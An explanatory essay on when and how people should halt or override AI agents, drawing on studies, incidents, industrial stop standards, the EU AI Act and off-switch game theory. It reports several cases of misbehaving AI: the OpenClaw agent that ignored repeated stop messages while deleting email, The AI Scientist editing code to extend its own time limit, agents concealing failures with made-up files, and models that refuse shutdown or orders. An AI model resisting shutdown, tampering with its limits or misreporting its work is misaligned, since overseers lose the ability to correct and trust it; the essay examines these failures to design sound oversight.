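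Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them its purpose. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The participants were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The experiment shows how many failures the check might prevent, but not how much good work it disrupts, because Anthropic does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands.

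### What a supervisor can see

Even an attentive supervisor may not be able to tell that an agent needs correcting. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The laboratory team reviewed the agents' work afterwards, so the report contains no live takeovers, but it shows the difficulties a live supervisor would have faced.

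In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. With different flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked. A supervisor who saw only the result would have had no reason to intervene.

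Showing the supervisor everything is not much better. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A supervisor would need about half an hour to read them, and the agents would have moved on by then.

One researcher in the laboratory had found a quicker check. When a fly walks, its left and right front legs alternate, so he plotted the positions of both legs and looked for two lines that rose and fell in turn. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. This check takes seconds, but it misses some errors. For example, the analysis uses one programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one, and an agent that doesn't adjust for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks right.

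Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. That person doesn't know when to press it or what state the task will be in afterwards.

### A task halted after the third of five steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old server to a new one. The agent plans five steps:

1. Copy records 1 to 5,000 to the new server.
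2. Delete those records from the old server.
3. Copy records 5,001 to 10,000 to the new server.
4. Delete those records from the old server.
5. Switch the company's website from the old server to the new one.

An operator sees a worrying message and halts the agent after step 3. The first 5,000 records are now only on the new server, but the website still looks up customers on the old one, so those customers cannot log in. The other 5,000 records are on both servers. If one of those customers changes her address, the website updates the old copy and leaves the new one out of date.

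The company has not permanently lost anything yet, but it easily could during the clean-up. An employee may assume that the new server holds only an abandoned copy and wipe it, destroying the only copies of the first 5,000 records.

The damage depends on when the operator halts the agent.

| Halted after | Records 1–5,000 | Records 5,001–10,000 | Customers the website can find |
|---|---|---|---|
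| Step 1 | Both servers | Old server | 10,000 |
| Step 2 | New server | Old server | 5,000 |
| Step 3 | New server | Both servers | 5,000 |
| Step 4 | New server | New server | 0 |
| Step 5 | New server | New server | 10,000 |

Stopping after step 1 does the company almost no harm. Once step 2 begins, finishing is normally safer than stopping, just as a pilot past decision speed normally continues the takeoff. Stopping does the most harm just before the end, when the website cannot find any customers.

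This holds only if the agent is doing the job properly. Suppose the operator halts it at step 3 and needs two hours to investigate. That would lock 5,000 customers out for an extra 120 minutes each, or 600,000 customer-minutes. But if the new copies are corrupt, step 4 will delete the last good versions of 5,000 records. If the company considers losing a record as bad as locking a customer out for a week (10,080 minutes), the loss equals 50.4 million customer-minutes. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance of corruption is more than 600,000/50,400,000, or about 1.2%.

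A shorter pause needs less justification. If the operator could check the copies in five minutes, the pause would take up 25,000 customer-minutes and be worthwhile at a chance of about one in 2,000. Before an irreversible step, a quick check is often better than a long halt or no halt.

### Making a task safe to halt

The simplest remedy is to reorder the steps so that the agent copies both batches, compares the copies with the originals, switches the website and deletes the originals last. An operator who halted the agent after the third step would then leave every record intact and the website working. The company would still need a way to carry over changes customers made during the copying.

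Software engineers have other remedies, which they developed mainly for programs that crash. A crash and a halt leave much the same mess.

A checkpoint is a saved record of a task's progress. An operator who has one knows that step 4 comes next and that the new server holds the only copies of the first 5,000 records. This prevents the disastrous clean-up and lets the agent resume where it stopped, but the customers remain locked out until somebody finishes or reverses the task.

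A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them happen or none do. The database treats the changes as provisional until the program confirms them and discards them if the program stops first. If steps 1 to 4 formed one transaction, stopping the agent after step 3 would leave all 10,000 records on the old server.

Transactions are routine within one database but harder across two servers. In the usual method, called two-phase commit, each server first guarantees that it can make the changes, and a coordinating program then tells both to go ahead. Even with this method, if the coordinator stops between the two phases, the servers may have to keep the records locked until it returns.

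Compensating steps, which each reverse the effect of an earlier step, work across more kinds of systems. After a halt at step 3, the system would delete the second batch from the new server, copy the first batch back to the old server, and then delete it from the new one. Somebody has to write and test these steps, and they can fail too. Some actions, such as sending customers the wrong email, can't really be reversed, and the company can only send an apology.

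An action is safely repeatable, or idempotent, if running it several times has the same result as running it once. "Delete records 1 to 5,000" is safely repeatable, but "Delete the first 5,000 records in the table" is not. If step 2 uses the second command and the operator halts the agent after it completes the step but before it saves a checkpoint, the agent runs the step again when it restarts. This time it deletes records 5,001 to 10,000, which it has not copied yet, so the company loses them permanently. Checkpoints therefore work best with repeatable actions, because a halt can always come after the agent completes a step but before it records it.

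These remedies are harder to apply to an AI agent than to an ordinary program, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes and nobody may have prepared a way to reverse them. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, but a series of reversible actions can still be difficult to undo if nobody kept a record of it. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for firmer limits on agents, more visible work or reversible actions.

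Some halts in real use may have done harm. Baumann and colleagues examined the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings in their data. The most common failures included interruptions that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. But a language model rated each session on how well it went overall, so a session that ends early will score badly even if the user prevented a disaster. The ratings also don't show whether the halt left files half-changed. Programmers have some protection against that because they usually keep earlier versions of their code and can return to one, but doing so does not restore a database that the agent has altered.

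### The agent that kept deleting email

An override can also fail because the agent carries on. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computers and can control through a chat app. The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

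Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account on his blog. She asked the agent to look through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. During compaction, the agent lost her instruction to wait.

Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later exchange with the agent, in which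 she wrote that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it tried to. Yue was using Gmail, which normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover any that were deleted.

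The screenshot does not make clear whether the agent processed her messages and carried on or had not reached them yet. Either way, they were requests that would work only if the agent complied.

An agent may also tamper with a limit meant to stop it. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Such a limit is more reliable if the agent cannot change it.

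Each email that Yue's agent deleted was a separate loss, so stopping it at any moment would have saved the rest. Her attempts to stop it failed for at least three minutes, which gave it time to delete more. With the customer records, however, an immediate stop could be the most harmful choice, so an operator who has only one way to stop an agent will sometimes have the wrong one for the situation.

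### Stop categories for industrial machines

Engineers who design industrial machines solved a similar problem by defining several kinds of stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories. The last column of the table, which is not part of the standard, gives rough equivalents for software agents.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for an agent |
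|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its moving parts lose power immediately | Kill the agent's processes and withdraw its passwords |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop under power, then loses power | Let the agent finish or undo the current step, then withdraw its access |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | Pause the agent, which keeps its access and its place in the task |

Some machines are safer to stop with the power still on. A heavy grinding wheel may spin for minutes after the power is cut, although its motor could brake it in seconds. An electromagnet holding up a steel plate will drop it if its power is cut. A car's minimal risk manoeuvre is a controlled stop because a car that lost all power on a motorway would have nothing steering it.

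Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. Category 2 is not acceptable because the machine still has power and could move again. An emergency stop must also override all the machine's other functions, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

Yue's messages were in effect a request for a category 2 stop, and killing the processes was a category 0 stop. For the customer records, category 0 would be a poor choice during step 3 because it could leave a batch partly copied, with no note of where the copying ended. Category 1 would let the agent finish the batch and save a checkpoint. Category 2 would suit the five-minute check before step 4, since the agent could continue immediately if the copies were good. If an attacker had hijacked the agent and was using it to steal the records, the operator should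 choose category 0 and deal with any partly copied data afterward.

Cutting the power to a motor eventually stops it, but killing a software agent does not recall the commands it has already sent to other computers. If the agent has told a mail server to delete 1,000 messages, the server may delete all of them after the agent is gone. The agent may also have started other programs that continue without it. To get the same effect as cutting the power, an operator has to kill the agent, stop those programs, and withdraw the agent's access to other systems.

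### The safe state in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a way to halt a high-risk system, and requires the halt to leave it in a safe state. In the customer records example, a button that only killed the agent would not meet the second requirement, because with the original order of steps the records are not in a safe state between the start of step 2 and the end of step 5. To meet both requirements, the developer would have to reorder the steps or add one of the other remedies.

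The Act does not define a safe state, so the developer has to decide what it means for each system. The developer must build human oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the organisation using it to put in place. The required measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A system that only ranks documents may need little more than an off switch, while one that changes records in several databases may need a way to undo half-finished work.

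Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, and stay aware of the temptation to rely too much on its output. The people who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were able to refuse but rarely did, so the power to stop a system is unlikely to be enough by itself.

These rules apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as one, but an email assistant like Yue's or an ordinary coding agent would not. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a company can sell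 an agent that screens job applicants in the EU without having to give it a stop button under Article 14.

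## When to override an AI agent, and how to build the mechanism

A company that gives its staff a way to stop an agent also has to tell them when to use it. The break-even rule p* = d/(r + d) is a starting point, but it treats a wiped customer database and a wasted afternoon as equally bad, leaves out timing, and covers only one kind of override at a time.

### How likely a failure has to be

Suppose a supervisor notices something odd and thinks there is a probability q that the agent will fail if left alone. A failure costs L, and spoiling a task that would have succeeded costs M. In this calculation r and d are rates per override: r is the chance that an override rescues a failing task, and d is the chance that it spoils a healthy one. On average, overriding saves q·r·L and costs (1 − q)·d·M, so it is worthwhile when:

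q > d·M/(r·L + d·M)

With r = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the threshold is 25% if L and M are equal. If a failure costs $100,000 (L) and a spoiled task costs $2,000 (M), the threshold drops to about 0.7%.

Overrides that are usually unnecessary can therefore still be right. If a supervisor overrides an agent at 1,000 moments when the chance of failure is 1%, the agent would have succeeded in 990 of them. The supervisor spoils 198 of those 990 tasks, which costs $396,000, and rescues six of the other ten, which saves $600,000. The company is $204,000 better off, even though the supervisor does harm 33 times as often as good. A manager who looked only at the share of overrides that turned out badly would wrongly tell this supervisor to stop.

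The supervisor's time matters more for small tasks. If each intervention takes time worth c, the threshold becomes (d·M + c)/(r·L + d·M). For a task where a failure and a spoiled success each cost $20, $5 of the supervisor's time raises the threshold from 25% to 56%. It is usually better to let the agent finish such a task and then check the result, as did most of the developers in the study by Baumann and colleagues.

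An organisation can use the formula in advance to decide which kinds of action do so much damage when they go wrong that somebody should always check them. A supervisor can't apply it from moment to moment, because nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance of failure from a 1% chance.

### Needed, and still able to work

An early override may disrupt a system that was about to recover, and a late one can't prevent the failure. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, studied this problem in a driving simulator. A driving model controlled the car, and a second program with exact data about nearby vehicles could take over. The researchers wanted the takeovers as training examples for the driving model. Their trigger works like this:

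1. The second program predicts a collision that calls for emergency braking.
2. It simulates full braking along the planned path. If that would avoid the collision, the driving model keeps control.
3. If braking isn't enough, the program tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 20 centimetres, up to 3 metres.
4. If one of these paths works, the program takes over once the predicted collision is less than 1 second away. It takes over up to half a second sooner if it finds a workable path in two out of four consecutive checks.
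5. If no path works and the collision is less than 1 second away, the program brakes as hard as it can.

Zhong and colleagues compared this trigger with three simpler ones on recordings of 276 stretches of driving that ended in a collision and 699 that did not. They counted a trigger as well timed if it first went off in the 2 seconds before the collision.

| Trigger | Well timed | Too early | Never | Went off with no collision |
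|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two programs steer differently | 39 | 235 | 2 | 618 |
| The driving model slows down too little | 14 | 259 | 3 | 660 |
| A collision would follow if nobody changed speed or direction | 138 | 133 | 5 | 416 |
| Braking is no longer enough, but another correction works | 180 | 40 | 56 | 204 |

Disagreement between the two programs was a poor reason to take over. They steered differently at some point in 88% of the drives that ended without a collision, because there is often more than one good way to drive. A reviewer makes the same mistake by interrupting an agent whenever it works differently from how they would.

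The new trigger had the best timing but missed 56 collisions, while the trigger that assumed constant speed and direction missed only five. If early takeovers prevent collisions as well as late ones do, the constant-speed trigger could prevent 51 more collisions but would cause 212 more unneeded takeovers, or about four for each additional collision prevented. That would be worthwhile on a real road, where missed collisions do damage, unless the takeovers were themselves dangerous.

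When Zhong and colleagues delayed the takeovers by 0.3 seconds, the share of takeovers followed by a collision with the same road user rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over up to 0.3 seconds sooner made no clear difference. In a separate analysis, 95.4% of the second program's plans avoided the collision when it was 1.6 to 2 seconds away, but only 58.0% did in the last 0.4 seconds. Even when the program found no workable path and just braked, the car hit the road user in only about 17% of cases. A prediction that it is too late to avoid a collision is therefore not a good reason to do nothing.

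The program could react instantly, but human drivers in the simulator studies took 2.7 seconds on average to react, so a trigger 1 second before impact would be useless to them. A system that relies on a human has to alert that person earlier, when it is less clear that anyone needs to act, so its designers have to accept more unnecessary overrides.

### Where an agent differs from a car

For a software agent, the equivalent of a crash is usually an irreversible action, such as sending a payment. A program can hold that action until someone has reviewed it, whereas nobody can pause a car at 120 km/h while the driver checks the mirrors. Many agents can wait an hour with little harm, unless the task has a deadline or the agent has left something half done.

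An agent's work is much harder to grasp at a glance than a road. A driver who looks up from a film recognises most of what is on the road, but an agent's supervisor has to piece the situation together from the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it uses, the data it sends to them and its exchanges with other programs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this material arrives quickly, is scattered across components and can change or disappear before anyone has read it. In practice, the supervisor may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan. Many supervisors are also trying to do their own work with the agent at the same time.

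Most of the design choices below are meant to help the supervisor use a pause to find out what the agent is doing.

### Responses between doing nothing and stopping

A supervisor who can only stop an agent or leave it alone often has two bad options. Suppose again that a failure costs $100,000 and a spoiled task costs $2,000. Stopping the agent prevents 90% of failures but always loses the task (r = 0.9, d = 1). Pausing it before its next irreversible action so somebody can check its work prevents 60% of failures, because the checker misses some faults, but it spoils 2% of healthy tasks.

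| Chance of failure | Average gain from stopping | Average gain from pausing to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$1,540 | $260 |
| 2% | −$160 | $1,160 |
| 20% | $16,400 | $11,970 |

Pausing is better until the chance of failure reaches about 6%. Above that, stopping is better because it prevents more failures. Without the option to pause, the supervisor should do nothing at a 2% chance of failure, and would give up an average gain of $1,160.

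Other responses fill the gaps between these two:

| Response | When it suits | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The next action is irreversible | A deadline passes, or half-finished work stays exposed |
| Question | The supervisor needs a fact that the agent's records contain | The agent abandons a correct approach |
| Narrower permissions | The work looks sound, but one type of action is risky | The agent can't finish the task |
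| Takeover | The supervisor has the facts and skill to do better | The supervisor acts before understanding the situation |
| Stop | The agent is doing damage, or an attacker controls it | The task is left half done |

Of these responses, the experiments with language-model agents tested questions and corrections most thoroughly. Vague requests to reconsider mostly did harm, while new facts often helped. A supervisor who only wants information should therefore get it from the agent's records where possible, rather than add a question to the agent's conversation.

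Mitchell and colleagues recommend narrower permissions, which they call "bounded autonomy", so that people are asked for approval only when a decision needs human judgement and automated checks handle the rest. They also propose offering the supervisor several possible actions at important points, instead of one to accept or reject. They drew these proposals from research on other kinds of automation and have not tested them on agents. But participants in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, which is a good reason to send people fewer requests.

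Questions also burden the supervisor. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) considers automated cars that talk to their drivers and argues that a question is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes. The car also needs a plan for an ambiguous answer or none at all. While an agent waits for an answer, it could continue with reversible work and hold everything else. If it treated silence as approval, it would go ahead with irreversible work whenever the supervisor was away.

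### Understanding before acting

In one of Feng's examples, a car approaching roadworks prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or may only be complying. Asking which lane is open would test this better, but would use up some of the time before the roadworks.

A click on "approve" has the same ambiguity. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, because people who see it first tend to agree with it. Reviewers could also state the assumption their approval depends on. These steps take time, and people often dislike systems that make them think harder, so a company should reserve them for high-stakes actions. It could also vary the length of the pause, as Liang and colleagues propose for cars, and allow more time for complicated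 tasks.

The supervisor also needs a short summary of where the task stands. For the agent that was moving customer records and halted after the third of five steps, it might read:

- **Goal:** move 10,000 records to the new server and switch the website to it.
- **Done:** copied all the records, and deleted records 1–5,000 from the old server.
- **At risk:** the new server holds the only copies of records 1–5,000.
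- **Next:** delete records 5,001–10,000 from the old server. Nobody can undo this.
- **Already sent:** no commands still waiting on other systems.

This takes less than a minute to read, and the third line would stop an employee from wiping the new server. The agent should not write the summary alone, because agents sometimes misreport their work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by making up files or presenting unsupported results. An ordinary program can build most of the summary from the log of commands, and reviewers can compare the agent's account with that log. Mitchell and colleagues also cite interviews in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, which is risky for the same reason.

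Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together. A reviewer can judge ten related edits more easily as a set than as ten separate requests, but this approach works only while the edits are reversible.

Nobody has yet shown that summaries like this reduce harmful overrides. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. A company could test the summary by giving it to a random half of its supervisors and comparing the two halves' rates of r and d.

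### Handing control back

A takeover makes the agent's information out of date. If the supervisor has edited a file or logged into a different account, the agent may carry on as though nothing had changed. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the end of a takeover is a good time to make the agent recheck its surroundings, but that a routine reminder during a run that is going well may do harm.

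Before handing control back to the agent, the supervisor should tell it what has changed and what it should no longer do. The mechanism could record the supervisor's actions automatically, so that nobody has to remember them. It should also prompt the supervisor to check whether the cause of the takeover is gone, since an agent that returns to the same broken web page will probably get stuck again.

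Failing to hand control back can also cause harm, as it apparently did with the robot planner that never returned it. A designer can prevent forgotten takeovers by having the system periodically prompt the human to confirm that they still want control.

### Practice against the loss of skill

People who watch a machine do their job get less practice doing it themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, r will fall and d will rise the longer someone supervises agents, even if the agents stay the same.

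Some of the closest evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies at several medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). After the AI was introduced, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between patients or in doctors' effort may explain some of the fall. Pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills they need to fly by hand. This is discouraging for people who supervise agents, because their job consists almost entirely of thinking.

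Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that uses an automated checker and pays to keep its human checkers in practice. When the automated checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation spends less on practice. Their numerical illustration compares two organisations:

| | Weaker automated checker | Stronger automated checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
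| Errors detected when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

These figures come from a model rather than a real workplace. The organisation with the stronger checker misses most errors when the checker first fails, but it starts retraining immediately and the gap narrows to 6 points within ten periods. Its staff could detect 50.6% of errors straight away if they accepted false alarms in 20% of cases instead of 5%. But for people supervising agents, each false alarm could lead them to override an agent that is doing well.

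Retraining after a failure also comes too late to help with that failure. Gan and Gan calculate that if staff lose 10% of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to work, staff must start with 37% more skill than the minimum. Three periods of loss then leave them almost exactly at the minimum (1.37 × 0.9³ ≈ 1).

Some regulators require practice for this reason. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Practice is easy to neglect when nobody tracks it. The FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but a government auditor found three years later that the agency was poorly placed to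 determine how often pilots did so.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors of agents regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and treating missed ones as a sign that a supervisor needs a break or retraining. Testing only for missed errors would push staff to override more, so a company should also plant work that looks odd but is correct, and count how often people interrupt it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employees may learn to satisfy the measure without supervising any better.

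Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as a long plan unfolds. That difference is real, but much of their evidence about agents comes from interviews and self-reports. They make a stronger case that some practice is prudent than that supervising agents causes a large loss of skill.

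### Replaying overrides to measure the harm

The pilot test described earlier gives a company its first estimates of r and d, but both will change as the agent and its supervisors change. To keep the estimates current, the company can replay its overrides:

1. At each override, save the agent's conversation, its files and its pending actions.
2. Start several copies of the agent from that point in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect anything real, and let them run without the override.
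3. Compare their results with what happened after the override.

If the real task failed after the override but nine of ten copies finish it correctly, the override probably did harm. A single copy would not be enough, because agents sometimes fail by chance.

The company should also log each time a supervisor looked and chose not to act, along with the result, because any failures that followed show the harm of holding back. Feng recommends also recording the times a car does not prompt its driver, because prompts given mostly in easy situations will look more useful than they are. Assigning prompts at random avoids this problem, and Feng proposes doing so in simulators.

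Replays suit tasks involving files and code better than tasks involving people, because a sandbox can't reproduce people's replies. Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem, because their predictions assumed that other vehicles would not react to the car. That assumption is tolerable over 2 seconds, but over an hour-long task the replay could drift far from what would really have happened.

Good overrides can also improve the system. When Zhong and colleagues trained the driving model on their takeover data, its success rate on a set of test routes rose from 65% to 73%. Leaving out the data from the well-timed takeovers made the trained model about 8 points worse. But a company that trains an agent on its supervisors' decisions should first use replays to remove the harmful ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals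 rewards smooth plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

### The off-switch game

One possible response to harmful overrides is to let a capable agent refuse them, as UN Regulation No. 157 lets a car weaken a driver's steering input that would cause a crash. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has reason to accept being switched off. The robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

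Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the agent off is worth 0. The human knows which value is correct but makes the wrong choice with probability e.

value of acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is better when 6 − 10e is greater than 2, which means the human's error rate, e, is below 40%. The robot would itself be wrong 40% of the time if it acted at once, so in this example it should defer to anyone more reliable than itself.

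A human who never errs is always worth waiting for, however confident the robot is, because such a human blocks only bad actions. For fallible humans, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that assumes the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the action, and σ² measures its uncertainty about that value. S measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow the action as its true value rises, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain or when the human's choices depend more on the action's true value, and less reason when the human overrules it nearly at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

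Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes not defer. For example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about a child who accidentally switches on manual driving. It shows that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that infers what they want from their orders can do better than one that always obeys, provided its model of their preferences is right.

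A robot may wrongly disobey an order if its model leaves out something people care about. Suppose a delivery robot's model covers speed and fuel but not noise. Its owner orders it to take a slow route that avoids a hospital. Nothing in the model justifies that route, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and drives past the hospital. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with such incomplete models obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model made robots more obedient and did little harm.

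Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten or so orders and checks whether its model would have led it to do the same. If not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

### A stop that the agent cannot refuse

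Conditional deference can fail because it relies on the agent's estimates of both its own reliability and the human's. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the action with a 0.6 probability of being good has a 0.99 probability. It then calculates that it should wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time, so it overrules one who errs 10% of the time. Waiting for that human would have been worth 5, while acting at once is worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

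Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, develops this into an argument for a stop that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. In his example, a programming error reverses a sign in one robot in ten, so the robot pursues an outcome that may be disastrous. In half of those cases, the outcome is a loss of 50 for the human. A robot that decides for itself whether to obey ignores the order to shut down, because its faulty measure rates carrying on very highly. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The human can gain at most 2, so would be better off without the robot. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on request, the human can gain 1 whenever it works properly and lose nothing when it doesn't, an average gain of 0.9.

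A hard-coded stop needs only one small piece of the program to be correct, while an agent that defers conditionally is safe only if its whole model of human preferences is sound. People usually press a stop button because something else has failed, and the model is least trustworthy then. Carey calls the earlier theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Even a hard-coded stop fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the button works. Carey considered rewarding the robot for being shut down, so that it would have no reason to avoid the button. But a large reward made properly working robots shut down too, and a reward that exactly offset the robot's loss from shutdown failed if avoiding the button brought even a slight benefit. The stop therefore has to be beyond the agent's reach, for instance in a separate program that controls the agent's passwords.

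*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares a system that resists correction to an employee crafty enough to prevent anyone from firing them. An employer can tolerate a very stubborn employee who can still be fired. An agent that is allowed to rule its overseer incompetent has a similar way to avoid dismissal.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead defines the duty to shut down relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may differ between them. *Human Control* (2023) proves that one kind of agent that learns human preferences will shut down when it should, but only under four conditions, one of which is that the human never requests a shutdown needlessly. The Mountain View driver, the bail judges and the pilots who aborted takeoffs above V1 suggest that real people would not meet such a condition.

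The costs of the two kinds of mistake can help settle when an agent should have the power to refuse a stop. M is the cost of wrongly stopping a sound agent, L is the loss when a faulty agent refuses to stop, and f is the chance that an agent is faulty when somebody tries to stop it. Under the assumptions most favourable to refusal, every attempt to stop a sound agent is a mistake, and the agent correctly refuses. A faulty agent also refuses, and causes a failure. The power to refuse then saves money on average only if (1 − f)·M is greater than f·L, which means that f must be less than M/(L + M). With M at $2,000 and L at $100,000, that threshold is about 2%. People mostly try to stop agents that are behaving strangely, so the chance of a fault is probably higher than that, and the case for an unconditional stop is strong for ordinary software agents.

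The case for obeying a stop command is weaker where stopping can kill. If a needless stop does as much harm as a missed failure, the same calculation gives a threshold of 50%, and a system that is right much more often than its operator might do less harm by refusing to stop. But designers have better ways to prevent harmful stops than letting the system decide whether to obey. They can put the switch out of toddlers' reach, require a double press, or use a controlled stop like those on industrial machines. For a software agent, a simple program that the agent can't alter could let it finish its current step but cut it off after, say, 30 seconds.

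An agent can also object without resisting. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives top priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. According to Anthropic's *Being Broadly Safe*, this "does not mean blind obedience", but Claude should not actively undermine people with proper authority who tell it to stop an action. An agent built this way could warn its operator that halting now would lock 5,000 customers out of their accounts, then halt if the operator still wanted it to.
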